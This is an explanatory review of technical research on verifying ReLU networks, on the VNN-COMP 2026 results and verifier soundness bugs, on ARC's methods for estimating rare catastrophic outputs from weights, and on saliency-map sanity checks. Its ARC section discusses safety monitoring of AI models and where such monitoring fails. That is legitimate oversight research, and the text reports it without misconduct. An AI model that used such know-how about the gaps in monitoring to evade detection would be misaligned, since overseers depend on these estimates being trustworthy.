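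A benchmark made of random networks could therefore test the wrong thing. With changes of the usual size, most questions would have a counterexample that a simple search finds, so the verifier wouldn't have to prove anything to answer them. With very small changes, intervals would be enough. In the network with four hidden layers, intervals can prove a typical answer only for changes of up to about 0.000008, while real counterexamples begin at about 0.05. Questions between these limits would test how well a verifier can prove answers, but they may be hard for reasons that don't apply to trained networks.

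### What training can change

Xiao and colleagues show how much verification time depends on training. Their small digit classifiers all had two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons, and they checked every classifier with one exact verifier. They first used adversarial training, which repeatedly looks for small changes to an image that fool the network and trains it to resist them. Even with an hour per image, the verifier could prove the resulting network safe on only 19 of the first 100 test images.

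Xiao and colleagues then penalised large weights during training, which drives many weights to zero, and removed the very small weights that remained. With a limit of only two minutes per image, the share rose to 89.13%. They attribute the gain to fewer variables in the linear programs the verifier solves. The arithmetic for random weights suggests that sparse weights also keep the bounds tighter. Adversarial training alone favours sparsity to some extent. In a linear model, changes of size ε to the input can shift the output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so resisting them means keeping that sum small.

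Their second method targets unstable neurons directly. For each neuron with bounds l and u, they add the term −tanh(1 + u·l) to the training objective. The product u·l is negative when the neuron is unstable, so training pushes both bounds to the same side of zero. On the digits, this made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With a stronger penalty, the network had 16% as many unstable neurons and verification was 65 times faster, but accuracy fell by one point.

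The average time to solve a question fell from 2,970 seconds for the first of these networks to 0.49 seconds for the one with the stability penalty, while accuracy on unchanged images fell from 99.17% to 98.68%. The ratio of about 6,000 is rough because the time limits and the number of images differed, but it is large enough to show that a verification time for a trained network means little unless the reader knows how the network was trained.

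The stability penalty helped less on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and reduced accuracy more. It made verification 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, it raised the share of images that the verifier could prove safe from 7.09% to 20.27%, but lowered accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier of such images may need more unstable neurons.

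Their bounds also allow a rough comparison with random weights. In the third layer of their digit classifiers, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons by up to 128.5%, or a factor of a little over two. In the third layer of the random network above, the factor would be about ten. The architectures and the permitted changes differ, but interval bounds tested on random weights would probably look worse than they are on networks like the digit classifiers.

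In one line of later work, Duong and colleagues leave the network unchanged and look for neurons that become stable partway through the search. For instance, once the verifier has assumed that one neuron is on, others may be off for every input that is still possible, so the verifier doesn't have to split on them. Combined with parallel search and a rule for restarting, this method solved 12 times as many problems as their earlier verifier, NeuralSAT.

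Certified training instead includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective. For each training image, it computes an upper bound on how far a wrong label's score could exceed the correct label's under any permitted change to the image, then adjusts the weights to lower that bound. Interval-bound propagation uses the intervals described above as its bounds, so the network learns weights that keep them narrow.

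Even certified training doesn't make exact verification easy. For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six image classifiers from recent certified training. He had tested each on 10,000 images with α,β-CROWN, and 2,994 of the 60,000 cases were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds, according to Ladner and colleagues. Widening one of the networks raised its accuracy from 83.54% to 85.37%, but the share of images that the verifier could prove safe fell from 66.04% to 60.28%. The share of timeouts rose by almost eight percentage points, which is enough to account for the whole fall, so the wider network may be just as robust and only harder to check.

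As noted earlier, training can move the boundaries between linear regions away from the data, which also suggests that trained networks have fewer unstable neurons near real inputs. The most direct test would be to time a verifier on the same architecture before and after ordinary training, using the same images and several sizes of change to them. None of the works discussed here does this.

### Random noise and worst-case networks

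The hardest verification problems might depend on exact coincidences among the weights. If so, a little randomness would make them easy. Randomness has a similar effect on the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs. The method is slow on specially constructed problems, but adding a small amount of noise to them makes it fast on average.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves a limit on verifying networks that an adversary chooses and that independent Gaussian noise then changes in every weight and bias. Unless NP is contained in BPP, no exact verifier has an expected running time polynomial in the size of the network for every network the adversary could choose. If NP were contained in BPP, fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most researchers think is false.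 The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons each have at most three inputs, and for noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, on weights between −1 and 1.

The proof turns a logic problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all m clauses in a list, each with three parts, such as "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Each part of a clause has a value v, which is the input, or 1 minus the input if the variable is negated. For each clause, three neurons compute ReLU(v − ½), one for each part, with output weights of ⅔. A fourth neuron computes ReLU(average of the three values − ⅓), with an output weight of −1.

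If t of the three parts are true, the first three neurons contribute t/3. The fourth subtracts (t − 1)/3 if t is at least 1, and nothing if t is 0. A satisfied clause therefore adds exactly ⅓ to the output, however many of its parts are true, and an unsatisfied one adds nothing. Soltanalian also proves that inputs between 0 and 1 can't give a larger output, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers it. The largest possible output is therefore one third of the largest number of clauses that a single input can satisfy.

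This alone wouldn't work with noisy weights, because small errors in thousands of them would hide the difference of ⅓ made by a single unsatisfied clause. Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger known result, that it is NP-hard to tell problems in which every clause can be satisfied from those in which no choice satisfies more than 90% of them. The largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of at least m/60, or about 0.017m, on each side.

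The noise's effect is also proportional to m, but smaller. He bounds how much the output can change per unit of error in each weight, and these bounds add up to at most 23m. Since the average error is about 0.0004, the average change in the output is at most about 0.009m, which is less than the margin. Large deviations are so rare that the noise has at most an e^(−m/8) probability of changing the right answer. An exact verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore also solve the original logic problems quickly.

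The theorem has little to do with fully random networks. The noise is tiny compared with the weights that encode the clauses, so the noisy network computes almost the same function as the adversary's original. In Soltanalian's numerical tests on small blocks, the answers were no longer reliably preserved when he raised the noise to 0.063. He also points out that the theorem doesn't apply to typical trained networks. Training may produce wide margins or few unstable neurons, and a verifier could exploit either. The result only rules out a general argument that verification must be easy because real weights are never exactly aligned.

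### The networks in the competition

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Most of the networks were trained for ordinary tasks, such as classifying images, helping aircraft avoid collisions, or predicting how long a machine part will last. Others were altered or generated for the competition. None of the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce mentions a network left at its random starting weights.

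Two benchmarks, SAT ReLU and TLL Verify Bench, consist of generated networks. Manino's SAT ReLU contains 100 logic problems encoded as networks. TLL Verify Bench contains 32 randomly generated networks that combine linear functions in a fixed two-level design. Both involve some randomness, but their weights have a designed structure, so they are closer to hand-built networks than to randomly initialized ones.

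The number of properties that four of the tools proved shows how much depends on the networks:

| Benchmark | Networks | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | Bright | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | trained | 139 | 139 | 133 | 130 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | trained | 93 | 93 | 93 | 92 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | trained | 418 | 387 | 278 | 254 |
| Relusplitter | trained, partly rewritten | 96 | 70 | 58 | 51 |
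| TLL Verify Bench | generated | 20 | 20 | 19 | 8 |
| SAT ReLU | generated | 50 | 39 | 50 | 0 |

NNV came close to the winner on two sets of trained networks but proved none of the 50 unsatisfiable logic problems in SAT ReLU. Bright proved all 50 and PyRAT only 39, but PyRAT did much better than Bright on the sentence classifiers. Someone who picked a verifier for trained networks by its SAT ReLU results could easily pick the wrong one.

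Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. SuperSimple, Kaulen's deliberately basic entry, looks for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits a problem into smaller ones. It proved 161 of the 418 properties that hold on safeNLP, where each network has only 128 hidden neurons, but 53 of 64 on a distorted-digit benchmark, where the networks have at least 342,000 parameters.

The competition also can't show how hard a typical question about a trained network is, because several teams removed the easy ones. The vision transformer benchmark, for example, leaves out images for which a standard attack finds a counterexample or a simple bound gives a proof. Kaulen chose his 60 questions by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. α,β-CROWN's score of 3,164 out of 3,373 questions is therefore useful for comparing it with other tools, but not for estimating how often it would succeed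 on a new network.

An identity shows how Relusplitter can make stable neurons unstable without changing what the network computes. For any numbers s and τ,

s = τ + ReLU(s − τ) − ReLU(τ − s).

Suppose a neuron's sum s always lies between 2 and 4. The neuron is stable and outputs s. With τ = 3, the right-hand side gives the same output, but each of its two ReLUs can be on or off, so the verifier now has two unstable neurons instead of none.

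The best tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, still solved all 120 questions in the benchmark, while SuperSimple proved only 28 of the 96 properties that hold. These scores don't measure the slowdown, because the benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks and allows three times as long for the rewritten ones.

### Proofs that turn out to be wrong

A tool can score highly without proving anything. SobolBox, another entrant, samples many inputs, searches for the extremes of the output and reports that the property holds if the extremes it finds are acceptable. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still answered every question about the TLL networks correctly, as well as all 60 in a benchmark of aircraft controllers. The TLL networks have only two inputs and the controllers four, so a search can cover the possible inputs well. On image generators with five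 inputs, it received penalties for two wrong answers.

SoundnessBench is a harder test for a verifier that guesses or has a bug, because its networks contain planted counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues hid these near the edge of the permitted changes around random inputs. Training stops raising the wrong label's score once it leads by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the counterexample easier to find. They also trained each network to resist the attacks from the last 300 rounds. When they used only the latest attack, no counterexample stayed hidden. In two networks they examined, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classifies correctly.

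α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" every one of the false properties of one network with an average-pooling layer. The agreement between them was no reassurance, because both used the same library, auto_LiRPA, to compute bounds. The library assumed that the pooling window always moves by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without any warning when it didn't. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Random weights alone wouldn't have exposed it. The test needed a layer with an unusual setting and a property that somebody knew to be false.

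SoundnessBench can miss smaller errors, however. Zhou and colleagues broke the two verifiers by making their bounds too narrow, and on four of the networks they had to shrink the bounds by 26% to 50% before either tool gave a false proof. When they instead made the tools skip some of the cases after each split, they had to skip about 40% of them to get a false proof. A bug that makes every bound 10% too narrow would probably go undetected, but it could still produce a false proof on a trained network where the true margin is small.

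The test also becomes weaker as attacks improve, because a verifier that finds the hidden counterexample stops before it could produce a false proof. In the first tests, the tools found few of the hidden counterexamples. On the two new networks in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, while CORA, another verifier, found none.

For trained networks there is often no such check. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, and α,β-CROWN, which came second, reported 123. No tool found a counterexample. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug, as Marabou did in 2023. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that it has a bug here.

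Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is to require verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check, which would settle such cases. Some verifiers can already do this. A correct checker would make each proof trustworthy for any network, trained or random, but it wouldn't make proofs easier to find.

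## Can average behaviour still be computed from the weights after training?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use a network's weights to calculate how often it misbehaves across a whole distribution of inputs, whereas a verifier looks for a single bad input in a small set. ARC's estimator outperforms sampling on wide random networks, but training undermines the approximation it relies on, and so far ARC has only partial ideas for fixing this.

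### Why estimate an average from weights?

ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple plan for making an AI model safe. Let M be the model, and let C be a detector that outputs 1 if the model's answer is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. For inputs x drawn from some distribution, the probability of a catastrophe is the average of C(M(x)). Developers would train the model to lower this average while searching for distributions that raise it.

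Sampling can't measure the average if catastrophes are very rare. Suppose the catastrophe detector C outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the internals of the model and the detector show that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes roughly 3 million samples, compared with about 10¹⁸ for measuring the combination directly.

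ARC calls this kind of information about a network's structure an explanation, but doesn't expect anyone to read it. An explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because its only purpose is to be an input to an estimation algorithm.

### The matching sampling principle

Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an estimator given the right explanation can always do at least as well in about the same time without relying on samples.

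In the full statement, a network M with weights θ takes a random input x and a second input c, called the context. For every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε the estimator runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²) and

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

The context is there to stop the explanation from simply containing the answer. With a long context, there are too many answers to list, so the explanation has to describe the network in a way that helps with all of them.

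ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a word it hasn't formally defined. Informally, it means that the estimate can't rely on unchecked inputs behaving like checked ones. Say a network reads strings of 100 bits, the explanation implies an average output of 0, and the estimator checks a hundred different strings and gets an output of 1 on each. A sampling method would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2¹⁰⁰, because its estimate for every other string would stay at 0. If the network does output 1 on every string, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator can't give the right answer without that explanation.

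The principle is limited to matching sampling because some facts have no deeper reason. In ARC's example, a circuit reads 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can identify the bits that matter, but the estimator still has to check the combinations. If it has time to check only 512 of them, it will do slightly better than sampling.

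An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". Here, an explaining algorithm takes the whole training process as input, including the random choices, and builds the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

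ARC also hopes an estimator that always at least matches sampling will beat it by a wide margin on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit. The principle doesn't guarantee this, since it would hold even if the estimator only ever tied with sampling.

### Cumulant propagation

A random network has no learned structure to explain, so the explanation can be empty. Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, a method ARC introduced in 2022. It starts with the cumulants of the input. For standard Gaussian inputs, every mean is 0, every variance is 1, and all other cumulants are 0.

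Multiplying by a weight matrix W is the easy step because the mean, covariance and higher-order cumulants can all be updated exactly. If the activations have mean m and covariance matrix Σ, then after multiplication the mean is Wm and the covariance is WΣWᵀ. Updating a third-order cumulant, which involves three neurons at a time, uses three copies of W, and so on for higher orders.

The activation function is where the approximation comes in. If a neuron's sum is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average after a ReLU is

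μ·P(μ/σ) + σ·p(μ/σ),

where p is the density of a standard Gaussian and P is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below a given value. The new covariances come from an infinite series. For two Gaussian sums with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, the covariance after the ReLU is

r/4 + r²/(4π) + r⁴/(48π) + …

At width 256, the correlation between two neurons in the first layer of a random network is typically about 1/16. The first three terms of the series are then about 0.016, 0.0003 and 0.0000001, so the estimator can stop after two. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, which makes the terms shrink much more slowly. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate a neuron's variance separately, without cutting off the series, and similarly adjust higher cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. When they left out this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped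 falling as the networks got wider.

The ReLU also makes the activations non-Gaussian, so the estimator tracks cumulants up to some order K. A layer of width n has about nᴷ cumulants of order K. At width 256, that is 17 million for K = 3 and 4 billion for K = 4. When K is 3 or more, Wu and colleagues store them in a factorised form that reduces the running time by a factor of n.

The factorised method's squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. To reach a squared error of 1/n³, sampling needs about n³ runs of n² operations each, or n⁵ operations in total, while the factorised method needs about n³ operations with K = 3. A slightly stricter target requires K = 4, which takes about n⁴ operations and is still n times faster than sampling. Wu and colleagues' theorem therefore gives a time of O(n/ε²), compared with O(n²/ε²) for sampling, provided that ε² is at most about 1/n².

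These figures are for a fixed number of hidden layers, L. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows with depth as (L/n)ᴷ. This fits the earlier results at width 256, where the advantage over sampling shrank with depth and disappeared at eight hidden layers once K reached 4. Wu and colleagues expect a greater width to restore the advantage.

The estimators are still more efficient than quasi-Monte Carlo sampling in the shallower networks. Quasi-Monte Carlo spreads samples more evenly than random sampling does, but it was only 1 to 10 times as efficient. All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the estimators are often slower than sampling because ARC has made little effort to optimise the code.

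The estimator's advantage over sampling is even larger for rare events. To test this, Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. Estimating a small probability p from N samples gives a squared error of about p/N, whereas always answering 0 gives p², so sampling is worse than answering 0 when p is below 1/N.

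With K = 3, the estimator used about as much computation as taking 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, and it beat every other method until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times smaller.

### How training breaks the approximation

Three neurons are enough to show the problem. Let x be a standard Gaussian input, and let h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). A third neuron computes ReLU(−h₁ − h₂). Since h₁ + h₂ equals |x|, which is never negative, the third neuron always outputs 0, so its average output is exactly 0.

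When we propagate the means and covariances, h₁ and h₂ each have mean 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and variance ½ − 1/(2π), or 0.341. One of them is always zero, so their product is zero and their covariance is −1/(2π), or −0.159. Their sum therefore has mean 0.798 and variance 0.363. These values are correct, but a Gaussian with this mean and variance is negative about 9% of the time, so treating the sum as Gaussian gives the third neuron an average output of about 0.026.

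Tracking one more order would remove most of the error here. The distribution of |x| is skewed because it stops abruptly at zero, and the first correction for skewness lowers the estimate to about 0.004. In a large network, though, tracking every high-order cumulant would take too much computation, so the estimator needs a way to select the ones that matter.

The sums x and −x in a pair like this have a correlation of −1, so the powers of r in the series don't shrink. Such a pair is very unlikely to arise by chance in a wide random network, where each neuron's sum is also nearly Gaussian, as explained earlier. But training can produce these pairs wherever they are useful, for instance when a network needs the size of a quantity but not its sign.

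Wu and colleagues' own experiments may show an early sign of this problem. Their estimates are differentiable, so they can replace samples in training. They used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the smaller network stops being random as it learns. These networks are also very narrow, which makes the estimates worse even without training.

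### Advice from the training process

The advice that ARC hopes to update after each training step would identify which deviations the estimator should track. For the three neurons above, the advice would only need to include the fact that the first two receive opposite inputs. The estimator could then work with |x| directly.

Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training has selected, plus a random part. They borrow the idea from Terence Tao, who describes a similar split in mathematics. The earlier example of a matrix with one learned direction is a simple case. If the estimator received that direction as advice, it might handle it exactly and treat the rest of the matrix as random.

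A more general version would involve finding a structured distribution from which the trained weights could be a typical draw. ARC describes this as a kind of compression and doubts that it will work quite as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights. The estimator might then need a compressed description of the function's output, which a description of the weights wouldn't provide.

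A short description can also take too long to use. In an overview of the research agenda, a researcher at ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play games without any human games to learn from. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights, but recovering the weights from them means repeating the training. The researcher suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

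ARC wants to collect the advice during training because it may be impossible to find afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no one can learn anything from its code in a reasonable time beyond what its inputs and outputs already show. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, no practical analysis of the finished network would find the advice, but an algorithm that had tracked the structure as it formed during training could still describe that structure.

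All this is still a proposal. In its overview, ARC calls for good toy examples of turning structure into advice and says that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

### Partial steps towards trained networks

ARC has worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights stays random and only the output weights are trained. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work even for these networks. The method drops high-order cumulants, but for the worst choice of output weights these may be the largest, so dropping them could discard most of what matters.

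*Competing with sampling* describes a different approach, in which ARC approximates the whole function, up to the final activation, by a polynomial in the inputs and supplies the coefficients as the explanation. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside training. Each cumulant of the output is then an infinite sum of products of the coefficients. ARC can approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. In less extreme cases, it needs a way to tell which terms are negligible, and it hadn't found one when it published the post.

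Much smaller networks can be hard too if all their weights are trained. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with fewer than 1,500 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. In one task, a recurrent network reads a list of numbers one at a time and has to give the position of the second largest. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights that does this for three numbers, but not one with 432 weights that does it for ten. It has challenged other researchers to use the larger network's weights to estimate its accuracy as well as sampling does.

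The most successful method so far on trained language models has been searching for inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small transformers with one, two and four layers would give a particular word or word fragment the highest score. The outputs they studied had probabilities between about one in a billion and one in 100,000.

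Importance sampling and activation extrapolation are two kinds of method for estimating the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling samples more heavily from inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for that bias. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to its internal activations or final scores, and extrapolates from that distribution to estimate the rare output's probability. In tests, both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

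This is good evidence that other methods can beat sampling on trained networks. It isn't evidence that the weights alone are enough, because both methods run the model. Importance sampling can also miss a failure if the search doesn't find the inputs that cause it, which matters for safety. Wu and Hilton argue that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour will need new methods.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

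In May 2026, ARC opened its estimation problem to the public in a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer. They may use any method, including sampling. ARC encouraged them to use language models and predicted that the best possible methods wouldn't use sampling at all.

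The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), Phase 1 kept the width but increased the depth to 32. The computing budget was enough to run each network about 65,000 times. Scores on the public leaderboard combine the squared error with the share of the budget used. They are provisional because AIcrowd reruns the chosen entries on new networks before awarding the prizes.

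The leading methods in Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the participant jamesrahenry (2026), surveys the methods that entrants published. Plain sampling with the full budget had a squared error of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, and the most accurate published method reduced this to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

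The better samplers used the network's structure. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so an estimator can average over the length of the input exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams used a mathematical construction that spreads 66,048 directions very evenly. Many also used the weights or a small trial run to find neurons that are almost always on or off, which saves computation.

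Cumulant propagation worked less well in deeper networks. The first edition of *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that the gain from tracking third-order cumulants fell from 46-fold with four layers to 1.3-fold with 32. One team found a way to approximate the fourth-order cumulants with less compute, which cut the third-order method's error by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread samples.

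AIcrowd removed two suspiciously accurate entries at the end of Phase 1. After that, the top entry on the public leaderboard had a squared error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, about one-eighteenth that of plain sampling. Its entrants hadn't published their method, and the survey doesn't explain the result.

For Phase 2, which ran until 17 October, AIcrowd made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that this ratio largely determines the error. The budget again covered about 65,000 runs of each network.

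The change reversed the result. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo describes a cumulant method that was in tenth place on 10 September and scored about 200 times better than sampling. ARC's own third-order method would have needed 3.7 times the compute budget. 504aldo, who had Claude write all the code, reduced the computation by compressing the contributions from earlier layers. 504aldo's method also replaces most of the fourth-order information with a multiple of the covariance. The leader at the time was more accurate and used less computation, but 504aldo didn't know how.

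The shape of a random network can therefore determine which kind of method works better, even before training. jamesrahenry also compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling over a range of widths and depths, giving both the same small amount of computation. The depth at which sampling caught up rose from less than 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. At the size used in Phase 1, the two methods performed about equally well.

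Some of the progress may be specific to random weights. 504aldo's multiple of the covariance comes from a table of 16 numbers, one for each layer, fitted to eight of the contest's public networks. This works because every network in the contest comes from the same distribution, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers to suit a trained network. ARC says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, which cover a separate set of prizes, that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

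### Is a random network the right place to start?

One objection to ARC's plan is that trained networks may need entirely different techniques. If so, better estimators for random networks would not bring ARC closer to its goal. Cumulant propagation is accurate because neurons in a random network are only weakly correlated, and training can make them strongly correlated. When ARC turned to networks with trained output weights, it had to change its approach.

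ARC replies that even tiny trained networks are too hard to start with, and that a method for random networks provides something to adapt after each step of training. Its work on trained output weights gives this some support. The algorithm is different, but it still calculates cumulants and uses the same family of polynomials as the method for random networks.

Another reply is to look for a structured distribution of weights. If trained weights are a typical draw from some other distribution, an estimator that works on average for that distribution should work for most networks like them. This requires finding the distribution and designing an estimator for it, and ARC's results for independent Gaussian weights don't show that either is possible.

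More optimistically, simple trained networks may be no harder to analyse than random ones. ARC raises this possibility for one of its earlier problems, estimating how often a random vector lies on the positive side of every plane in a list. ARC can do this when the planes are random. It suggests that the problem might still be simple enough to solve without any explanation if a learning algorithm chose the planes.

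Trained image classifiers provide some evidence for this view. Fischer and colleagues (2022), whose work Wu and colleagues discuss, used means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognising MNIST digits. They used separate statistics for each digit's images, which captures some structure that a single Gaussian would miss. Low-order cumulants were therefore accurate enough to guide these networks' training, but estimating the probability of a very rare error would require much more accuracy.

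AlgZoo seems to be evidence that training makes estimation harder, since a trained network with only 432 weights is still too hard to estimate. But the network is also narrow and recurrent, and both properties make estimation difficult even without training. Wu and colleagues don't know whether an estimator can match sampling on narrow random networks when the permitted error is very small. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because they reuse the same weights at every step and can develop complicated structure by chance. A random recurrent network may therefore be harder to estimate than a simple trained MLP.

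## Do saliency maps depend on what the network has learned?

A saliency map is supposed to reflect what the network has learned, so replacing the trained weights with random ones should normally change the map. With some popular methods the map changes little, because it depends mostly on the image and the network's early layers. Researchers disagree about how much this counts against a method, since the trained and random networks should sometimes produce similar maps.

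### How the maps are made

Let S(x) be a classifier's score for one label, given an image x. The simplest saliency map is the gradient, ∂S/∂x, which is the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. Gradient-times-input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value. For a linear model with score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), and the product (w₁x₁, w₂x₂) gives each input's contribution to the score.

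Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline image b, usually all black, to the image x:

(x − b) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x dα.

The resulting values add up to S(x) − S(b). The average helps when the score has levelled off near x, so that its slope with respect to a pixel is almost zero there even though that pixel mattered.

The usual gradient calculation works backward from the output and, at each ReLU, passes a value on only if the neuron was active. Guided Backpropagation also sets negative values to zero at each ReLU, which gives much cleaner pictures.

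Grad-CAM gives a coarser map. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid showing where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last such layer, weights each by its average gradient, adds them up and sets negative totals to zero. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps before and after replacing trained weights with random ones. They used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. In the cascading version of the test, they randomised layers cumulatively from the top down to the input, which took 17 steps for Inception. In the other version, they randomised one layer at a time and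 left the rest as trained.

They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one of the maps' signed values and one of their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of their edges. Maps of pure noise scored close to zero on all four.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed, however many layers were random. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied Guided Backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They could hardly tell the resulting map from one made using the same architecture with completely random weights.

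The published result was too strong, however. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were randomised. Randomising the last layer still did not change the paper's own Guided Backpropagation maps.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) randomised parts of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier. Guided Backpropagation gave a blurry map when the first convolutional layer was random, and a map with much more background when a middle convolutional layer was random. But it gave nearly the same map whether the final, fully connected layers were trained or random. The method therefore depends on learned weights, but hardly on the ones that turn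 detected patterns into a label.

For gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients, the answer depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of Inception, the outline of a bird was still visible and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. But the correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

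### Shuffling the labels

For their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the training examples. On new images, these networks did no better than chance. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation map changed too, but still marked most of the digit as relevant. The Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps kept the shape of the digit, but many of their values changed sign. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone judging by eye could easily mistake these maps for explanations of how a network recognises digits.

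But a network that memorises MNIST images also has to use the digit, because the background is blank. A map that marks the digit may therefore be correct for both networks. The test does show that nobody can tell from such a map whether the network has learned the right labels.

### Why some methods redraw the image

Nie and colleagues explain the behaviour of Guided Backpropagation using a random network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. For an image patch y, a random filter w with output weight v is active if w·y is positive, and it then adds v·w to the gradient for that patch. The active filters all have a positive component along y. Their components perpendicular to y cancel on average, so their sum points along y.

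Guided Backpropagation adds up only the active filters with positive weights v, which gives an approximate copy of each image patch. Together, these patches form a copy of the image, whichever label the map is meant to explain. The ordinary gradient also includes the filters with negative v, which cancel the positive ones and leave noise. With N filters, the copy in the Guided Backpropagation map grows in proportion to N, while the noise grows only in proportion to √N.

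The copy of the image is more accurate when each filter covers fewer pixels. For 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters would keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected network, where each neuron receives the whole image, produced a worse copy even with 70,000 hidden neurons than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

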